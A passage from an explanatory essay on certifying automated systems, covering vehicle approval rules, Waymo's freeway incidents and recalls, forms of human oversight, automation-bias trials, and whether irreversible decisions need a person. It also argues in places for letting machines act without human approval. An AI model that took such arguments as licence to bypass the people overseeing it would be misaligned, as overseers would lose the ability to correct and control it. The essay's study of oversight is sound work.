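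Approvals under Regulation No. 185 also carry over between member countries, so once one authority approves a car, other countries generally have to accept the decision. Mutual recognition works well for headlamps, because laboratories that measure the same lamp should agree, but authorities may reach different conclusions from the same safety case. A company can therefore apply to the authority it expects to be easier to persuade.

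Regulators can set a numerical safety target without bringing back rigid tests. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, sets out an approval procedure and suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. To demonstrate that rate directly, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo has driven. A company could not do this before launch, but it could still use the target in a safety case to decide how rare each dangerous fault must be and when crashes in service have become too frequent.

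I think the drafters were right to build the rules around a safety case, but they should have included a target of this kind. They may still add one. The group that maintains the rules expects at least two rounds of amendments, and the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes the careful-driver benchmark. China has told the forum that its national regulation, based on the UN text, will contain more detailed provisions.

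### Self-certification in the United States

An American car maker certifies for itself that a car meets the federal vehicle safety standards and can sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate or order a recall later. By law, the standards must be objective and measurable, so that a company can tell whether it complies.

The system works for brakes because a company can measure a stopping distance and anyone else can repeat the measurement. But in May 2026 no federal safety rule covered automated driving itself, according to Inside Global Tech. A robotaxi's certificate is evidence about its brakes, lights and airbags, but not about whether it will stop for a school bus. Some existing standards also assume a human driver. NHTSA (2025) reviewed 81 standards to find out how they apply to new designs such as cars without a steering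 wheel.

The Alliance wants any American version of the UN rules to preserve self-certification. This would be hard to reconcile with a safety case, whose reliability depends on who challenges it. A company that certified its own safety case would judge its own evidence, as most providers do under the AI Act. The United States needs numerical limits that outsiders can check if it keeps self-certification, or independent reviewers if it prefers safety cases.

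For now, states fill part of the gap. California requires companies to get a permit before deploying driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can change the permit at any time, as it did in November 2026.

### What monitoring caught

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, and in June it recalled thousands of cars. CBS News reported that some of the cars had driven past signs closing a ramp. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software or restricting where it may go, and the owner does not have to take it to a garage.

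The problem came back after Waymo resumed the service. Recall documents described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

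Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these incidents would not appear in its crash statistics. Its main comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. Workers on foot stand in those lanes, and a regulator should not wait for a statistically significant number of deaths before acting. Waymo could fairly reply that human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, and nobody has published how often either does so. The DMV acted narrowly, removing one operating condition and leaving the city service, where the evidence is strong, in place.

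Monitoring could have been faster. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in just over five weeks before the three incidents on 9 November. Locherer and colleagues' warning indicators would suit this case well. If the safety case had claimed that the repaired cars stay out of closed lanes, and had included a rule to suspend freeway rides after a second failure, Waymo would probably have stopped those rides in October.

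On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Rivers reports that they cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns police who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to this second recall, in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A large fleet will eventually encounter a sequence like this that a tester might never think of. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, before it filed this recall.

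Fixes can also fail. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the update.

Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. A single set of rules would be simpler for manufacturers. However, a state permit allowed a regulator to take Waymo's cars off freeways within days, while the company was still working on a recall. A federal law that removed such permits would need to give NHTSA the power to act just as quickly.

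California's ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault. This amounts to an approval test for one operating condition, and the number of trials required is manageable. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. It could stage some on a track, simulate others, and drive through the rest with a person at the wheel.

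## What "human in the loop" means and how well it works

People use the term "human in the loop" loosely. It can mean a test driver who can brake at any moment, a radiologist who reads a scan after the software has flagged it, or a hospital manager who decides once a year which patients the software may handle alone. These roles vary greatly in how well they protect people. If a certificate relies on a person to catch the machine's errors, the certifier needs to know exactly what that person does and how many errors they catch.

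### Four arrangements

It helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | The person's job | At the hospital | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, using the machine's output as one input | The software reports "no bleed", and a doctor decides on the clot-dissolving drug | No drug |
| Human in the loop | Approves or rejects each action | The software prepares an order for the drug, and a doctor must sign it | No drug |
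| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the machine | The software orders the drug, and a doctor has two minutes to cancel | The patient gets the drug |
| Limits set in advance | Decides when the machine may act alone | The hospital lets the software order the drug for adults with a sharp scan | The patient gets the drug if the case is within the limits |

If a doctor has to sign each of the software's orders, distraction delays treatment, but if the doctor can only cancel orders, distraction lets the software's errors through. EASA makes similar distinctions for aircraft in its levels of authority.

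A single product can have two kinds of human oversight at once. The scan software moves urgent scans up the queue by itself and staff can move them back, so a human is on the loop for the queue. For decisions about the drug, the software only gives advice.

An approval step can also become a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody, but they frequently followed the tool. Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, adding a person to the process does not stop a system from being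 high-risk.

### What a real check needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs time, information, competence, authority and an opinion that does not depend on the machine's answer.

A radiologist with thirty seconds per scan can confirm an obvious bleed but may well miss a thin one. To check the software's reading, she also needs the full images, the patient's notes and the software's record on thin bleeds. A junior doctor who can't read scans unaided can't do this check. The EDPS gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what happens when people overseeing software lack the time, information or skill they need. Software on the aircraft sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little information and training struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

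Human overseers need more than permission to overrule a system. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software may have to explain herself, while one who follows it can blame the software. The EDPS therefore wants operators to be able to intervene without fear of repercussions, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). In England in 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

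Independence is the hardest of the five to arrange. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI did better than either alone because the two made different errors. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its errors and lose this advantage. The hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's answer.

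That doesn't work when the software sorts the queue, because a scan's position reveals whether the software flagged it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting raises the share of cancers in a radiologist's reading list, which may unconsciously change how readily she reports one. At the hospital, this would matter most for the unflagged scans, which include the bleeds the software missed.

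### What Article 14 demands

The AI Act's article on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
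- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The scan software can be stopped safely as long as it only sorts the queue, because staff can go back to reading scans in order of arrival. If it ordered the drug, a stop button would be useless once a nurse had given the injection, so the button would protect the patient only if the software had to wait long enough for someone to press it.

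The last paragraph of Article 14 comes closest to requiring an independent check. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this for brain scans. The rule also has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where national or EU law may treat it as disproportionate.

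Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the hospital controls many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and training. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider and the hospital should each be responsible for the causes they control.

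They also worry that providers will meet the duty with a notice against trusting the machine too much, or will design systems that encourage users to overrule them too often. A radiologist who has read twenty warnings about missed bleeds may start to see bleeds that aren't there and withhold the drug from patients who need it.

### Can a certifier test oversight?

A certifier can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but will find it much harder to determine whether a tired doctor will press it in time.

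*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of verifying them. It divides the methods into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. Five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time or that the system keeps logs. A maker could pass all seven without anyone measuring how many errors a reviewer catches.

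*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a better but more expensive option. Testers would have reviewers oversee a system for a set time and measure whether the reviewers notice its errors and overrule it correctly. This takes expertise in psychology as well as software. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and testers may have to repeat the study when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a study where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

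DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until 7 October.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that a regulator is no better than a client at verifying that a person can override a system. That seems too strong, because a regulator can demand a trial in which the right answers are known and the machine is sometimes wrong. But no trial before sale can show how each hospital will staff its night shifts. The maker could test whether its design lets competent radiologists catch errors, and each hospital could then test its own staff.

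It is even harder to prove after an accident that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one wrong decision does not reveal a bias, because the same doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI. They suggest that experts look at records such as time stamps. If a doctor approved 200 scans in a row, each within five seconds, experts could conclude without a psychological experiment that she wasn't checking them.

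### What people and machines achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

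| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

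Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which counts against the expectation that transparency will make oversight work. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to people paid to take part online. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between fixed options, which is the radiologist's task.

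The right comparison depends on what the hospital is deciding. If radiologists will read every scan anyway, the hospital should compare their performance with and without the software, and the average result is encouraging. If the radiologist is proposed as a safeguard for software that is already more accurate than she is, the hospital should compare the pair with the software alone, and the −0.54 suggests that adding her could make the results worse.

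### When the machine is wrong

Averages don't show how people behave when the machine makes an error, which is what matters most for a safeguard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment closer to the hospital's, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI that raised some false alarms.

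| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, and the most experienced readers of brain scans ignored all the false alarms. But the brain-scan figures come from only 30 readings per group. In the mammogram experiment, the machine was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so readers might have performed differently with a real product.

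Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, though students lost 9.6. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

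### Trials with newer models

Language models write fluently, which may make their errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

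All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped. But the doctors knew about the danger and still followed wrong advice, which suggests that the awareness Article 14 requires is not enough by itself.

Evidence that looks convincing can mislead the person checking an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

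The danger appeared when a doctor was right and the AI was wrong. In those cases, doctors who judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, but the gap is large. The sources also helped doctors accept correct advice, so removing them would take away that benefit.

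The researchers' counts also imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had always accepted its answer. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in older experiments.

Doctors can also trust a good AI system too little. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American doctors cases that general practitioners had sent to specialists, and randomly varied whether they could use GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI, but many AI systems scored higher alone. Doctors often left out the model's good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's. The automatic grading was strict about omissions, which may exaggerate the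 problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises three earlier randomised trials, also finds that doctors with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone.

Oversight worked well in some trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those. The 12 leave out cases in which a pathologist would have been wrong anyway, so the trial does not show that pathologists would catch 90% of errors elsewhere.

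A well-designed aid can improve human review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Unlike a general warning, the light showed doctors which answers to doubt. But doctors who come to rely on the light must check it too, and a green light on a wrong answer could do real harm.

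### Skills that fade

Reviewers may lose skill because the machine does the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction (Ynetnews, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*). The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) beforehand and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

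HMP Global Learning Network reports that the drop was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, allowing for the margin of error. The study was observational, so other changes during the same period, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors lost a skill or just paid less attention when the AI was off.

Either explanation would be a problem for the hospital, because its safety case depends on radiologists being able to catch the software's misses and read scans without it in an outage. If their unaided reading gets worse after two years with the software, the evidence collected at launch is out of date. The hospital could check by having each radiologist read some scans without the software every month.

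### The arithmetic of a second look

A good reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a machine errs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 90% of its errors leaves 1 error in 10,000 cases, and one who catches 20% leaves 8. But reviewers also overturn correct answers. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is

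e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

| Machine's errors per 10,000 cases | Reviewer catches | Reviewer wrongly overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 8 |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | about 101 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 190 |

When a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors reduces the total only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 1 in 1,100 correct answers. A reviewer who catches as many but wrongly overturns 1% of correct answers adds about 10 errors per 1,000 cases, far more than they remove. The same reviewer cuts the errors of a much weaker machine by four fifths. This may partly explain why people improved weak AI systems and held back strong ones in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

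But some errors are more harmful than others. In this example the reviewer adds about 11 errors for each one removed. If the removed error would have been a fatal injection and the new ones are short delays, the review is well worth it. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the ratio is 50 to 1. The hospital can influence which kind of error the reviewer adds. If doctors can cancel the software's order for the drug on their own, but need a colleague's agreement to give the drug against the software's advice, the errors they add will mostly be delays.

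### When the human is there for show

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these rules expect of them, so the rules legitimise flawed systems by letting agencies adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise defend, on the grounds that a person will correct the mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the job and that the proposed oversight works.

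Privacy regulators have come close to the same view. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), which brings together data protection authorities, said in a resolution that human oversight cannot adequately remedy a fundamentally flawed system. On this view, the maker of scan software that misses two in five bleeds should not get a certificate by promising that a radiologist will catch the ones it misses.

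In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the operator nearest to it absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone, but American accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that nearly always works.

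A radiologist who signs off 200 scans a night is in a similar position. If one is misread, her name is on the record, even though the hospital set her workload and the maker designed the screen. The EDPS warns against putting a person in the process as a way to deflect accountability.

These are strong objections to assuming that oversight works, but they are weaker against oversight that someone has measured. Certifiers can test the person and the machine together. If the scan software misses 1 bleed in 100, a test on 300 bleeds will contain only about three misses, too few to show how many a radiologist catches. Testers therefore have to collect many more scans that the software got wrong and mix them with ordinary ones. Suppose radiologists also miss 40% of the bleeds that the software missed, and wrongly dismiss 1 in 200 of those it flagged. The pair then misses 0.4% + 0.5%, or about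 0.9%, of bleeds, hardly better than the software's 1% alone. A certifier who looked only at the 40% would expect a much larger improvement.

Radiologists in such a test may be unusually alert because the software is wrong so often. The hospital can measure how alert they are in daily work by planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to bag scans. With 1,000 suspected strokes a year and a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, radiologists would see about one real error a year. If the hospital planted 30 more, a radiologist who catches 90% would find about 27 and one who catches 20% would find about six, so a year would be enough to tell them apart. The planted scans would need to come from archives, and the system would have to reveal each one as soon as the radiologist had read it, so that nobody spent more time on it while a real patient waited.

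Measuring how many errors staff catch also changes who can fairly be blamed when they miss one. If the hospital knows that its night staff catch only six of 30 planted errors and doesn't change the rota, it will struggle to hold one radiologist responsible for the next missed bleed.

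## Should a person make the decisions that cannot be undone?

A hospital can plant errors among its scans to learn how well its radiologists catch them, but it still has to decide which actions need a person's approval. One popular rule is that a person should make every decision that can't be undone. Whether this rule makes sense depends on what counts as irreversible, and on whether the reasons for the rule require a person or only some kind of check.

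### Degrees of irreversibility

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take far more money or effort than waiting would have. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Staff who move a scan to the wrong place in the queue can move it back in seconds. A company that demolishes the wrong house can rebuild it at great expense but can't replace the family photographs that were inside, and nobody can reverse a patient's death.

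Whether a decision can be undone is separate from its severity, meaning how much harm it does if it is wrong. A bank that wrongly freezes a firm's accounts can do severe harm, but it can repair most of it by releasing the money and paying compensation. Deleting a blurred holiday photograph is permanent but harmless. Whether a decision can be undone is also separate from its urgency, meaning how fast the harm from waiting grows. A worker who smells gas must shut the valve at once but can open it again later. Selling the family farm is hard to undo but can usually wait a month.

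An irreversible decision that is not urgent can easily wait for a person to make it, but there may not be time for a person to make an urgent one. People may confuse irreversibility with severity and urgency because some decisions, such as launching a missile, involve all three.

| Decision | If acting is the mistake | If not acting is the mistake | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the clot-dissolving drug | The patient may bleed to death | Brain tissue dies | More brain tissue every minute |
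| Withdrawing life support | The patient dies | The patient may suffer for longer, but doctors can still withdraw support later | Often little, for some days |
| Firing a weapon | People die | The target escapes or attacks | Perhaps nothing for a parked lorry, perhaps the ship for an incoming missile |
| Emergency braking | The car stops needlessly, and another may hit it from behind | The car hits someone | The collision, within a second or two |

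Neither giving nor withholding the clot-dissolving drug can be undone, so the rule would have to cover both decisions. Whether treatment can be stopped once it starts depends on the drug. Alteplase runs into a vein over about an hour, and a nurse can stop it partway if the patient gets worse, but tenecteplase goes in as a single injection. Doctors can then give treatments that help the blood to clot, but these don't restore damaged brain tissue.

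Withdrawing life support fits the rule best. Doctors can usually correct a wrong delay but not a wrong withdrawal, and they learn more by waiting. European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before predicting that a comatose patient will do badly.

The rule that a person should make irreversible decisions fits emergency braking worst. The machine's action is mostly reversible, since the driver can speed up again, and the permanent harm comes from failing to brake. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 metres in the second and a half that a driver may need to react, so the rule would leave the decision to someone too slow to make it.

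### Mistakes that come too late to correct

The simplest argument for having a person decide starts from the fact that people put up with unreliable tools because they can correct the results. If a decision cannot be undone, mistakes have to be caught before the machine acts. A person is the best available check, so a person should make the decision.

The last premise is the doubtful one, because a second scan, a different program or an hour's wait can also reveal an error. A defender can reply that a second program trained on similar scans will tend to fail on the same ones, whereas a doctor can ask the patient's daughter whether he fell that morning. That reply is good when the doctor has time to ask. It supports a check that uses different information, which a person will often carry out but doesn't have to.

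Some irreversible mistakes are also hard to detect. If doctors withdraw life support from every patient who a program predicts will die, nearly all of them will die, and the program will look very accurate. Requiring a doctor to decide doesn't solve this problem, because a doctor's own pessimism has the same effect. The hospital can learn how accurate the predictions are only from patients whom staff kept treating despite them.

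Another argument for having a person decide is that no feasible test can show that the worst failures are rare enough. A failure that never came up in testing may still be obvious to a person, so it is worth having one check decisions that would be permanent. Critics answer that nobody has tested the person on these failures either. But a reviewer can help as long as she fails on different cases from the software. She would probably notice a drug ordered for the wrong patient, but she would probably miss a thin bleed that the software also missed, because it is hard for anyone to see.

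Copies of one system can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals let software order the drug, and each hospital's software has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault this year. About ten hospitals will have one. If all 1,000 run the same version, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the fault and a 99% chance that none does. Hospitals can switch off the faulty software and repair the damage if its decisions are reversible. Otherwise, patients may die in many cities before anyone notices the pattern. On this argument, it is safer to have 1,000 different doctors decide, because they make different mistakes.

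Doctors also sometimes make the same mistake as one another. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack patients drugs to steady the heartbeat, until results from a trial in 1989 showed that some of these drugs raised the death rate. Medical habits spread over years, while a software update can reach every hospital overnight. That difference is a reason to have a doctor approve each dose, but it is equally a reason to update a few hospitals at a time or to buy from two makers.

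### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more exact version of the case for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Someone who waits can still build next year, when they may know more about what the wilderness is worth, but someone who has already built can't use what they learn. A comparison of expected costs and benefits that ignores this will favour building too often. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

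The value of keeping a choice open is called option value. It exists even for someone who isn't afraid of risk and cares only about the average result. But it requires that waiting bring information that could change the decision, so a doctor who approves whatever the software proposes adds delay and no option value.

Suppose a system proposes an action that gains 10 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, compared with doing nothing. The system is right with probability 0.95. Acting at once is worth

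0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now add a human review that costs 1 in delay and wrongly stops 10% of the good actions.

| | Gain from good actions | Loss from bad actions | Cost of review | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.5 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Review that catches 80% of bad actions | 8.55 | 1 | 1 | 6.55 |
| Review that catches 20% of bad actions | 8.55 | 4 | 1 | 3.55 |

The better review is well worth having, but the worse one leaves everyone worse off than no review. A review breaks even when it catches 39% of bad actions. Some, but not all, of the reviewers in the experiments described earlier would have reached that rate.

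In general, let p be the chance that the action is bad, c the share of bad actions that the review catches, L the loss from a bad action, w the share of good actions it wrongly stops, G the gain from a good action, and k the cost of the review. A review is worth having if

p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × G + k.

Irreversibility raises L, the loss from a bad action. If someone could undo the action for 5, L would be 5 instead of 100. The review, which catches 80% of bad actions, would then prevent an average loss of only 0.2 while adding one of 1.95, so it would be better to act at once and undo any bad action afterwards.

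The machine's reliability matters just as much. If it is right 99% of the time, acting at once is worth 8.9. A review that catches 80% of bad actions lowers this to 7.71, and even one that catches them all reaches only 7.91. But if a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 100, acting at once is worth −0.1 and the 80% review is worth 5.91. So human review of an irreversible decision is justified only if the possible loss is large enough, given the machine's error rate, and the reviewer is good enough.

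### Answerability, dignity and political control

Better machines would weaken all of these arguments. Others would survive even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), pointed out that people normally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine only if that person could foresee and control what it did. With a machine that learns, perhaps nobody can. Robert Sparrow applied a similar thought to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

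1. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer can't fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does, because she can't predict its choices.
3. The commander can't, because he doesn't control which target it selects.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The third premise looks too strong. A commander who releases a weapon into a town, knowing that it picks the wrong target one time in fifty, has chosen to run that risk and can answer for it, much as a drunk driver answers for whoever he hits. Sparrow's defenders can reply that the commander is responsible only if he knew the risk, and that if the maker told him the weapon was safe, no one is to blame. The responsibility gap then depends partly on testing, and it is wider for a machine that keeps learning in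 use than for a frozen version with a measured failure rate.

The argument supports having a named person with enough knowledge and power to be fairly held responsible. That person may be the officer who decided where the weapon could operate rather than the operator who approved its 200th target of the night. Including the operator only so that someone can take the blame would recreate the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

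The argument from dignity is that a person whose life is at stake is owed consideration by a being that understands what a life is, and that a machine can't give that consideration. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argued similarly in 2013 that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality.

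Artillery shells can't consider their victims either, and most people would presumably rather survive a machine's decision than die from a thoughtful human one. A supporter of requiring a human decision can answer that a gunner could still have held fire, and that the person whose life is at stake should choose whether to trust a machine for a better chance of survival. This answer treats medicine differently from war, since a patient can agree beforehand to let a machine decide, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes, while nobody asks the civilians in a war zone. Stroke patients fall in between, because many of them can't speak when they would need to be asked.

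The political argument starts from the premise that power over life and liberty is legitimate only if the people subject to it can contest its use and remove whoever holds it. Its second premise is that machines make this harder. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, but a government with autonomous weapons needs far fewer people to agree.

An elected parliament can authorise a machine to make certain decisions and later withdraw the authority. But withdrawal has to remain practical, and it won't be if the people who used to make the decisions have left or lost the skill. In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued over a broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei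 had favoured turning over life-critical decisions to it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Those positions are easier to reconcile for a single medical decision than for government as a whole. A state that let software run its army might be unable to stop, whereas a hospital that lets software order a drug can stop next week.

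### The case for letting the machine decide

Waiting for a person to decide is often not the cautious choice, though much of the case for human decision assumes it is. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and shocks the heart without anyone's approval. It sometimes gives a painful shock that the patient didn't need. But if a cardiologist had to approve each shock, a patient who did need one could die long before the approval came. Surgeons have implanted these devices since 1980, and hardly anyone proposes adding an approval step.

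Delay also does permanent damage in a stroke. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million nerve cells a minute, so a patient who waited ten minutes for a radiologist would lose about 19 million. A small hospital may have no radiologist at night, in which case it would have to choose between the software's judgement now and a person's in an hour.

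People may also be worse at the task. Suppose doctors give the drug to a patient with a bleed 3 times in every 1,000 treatments, a machine does so once, and every such mistake is fatal. Over a million treatments, insisting on a doctor would cause 2,000 more deaths. Anyone who defends the rule for the sake of dignity or answerability has to justify those deaths to the families. Having a doctor review the machine's decisions may not help either when the machine is this accurate.

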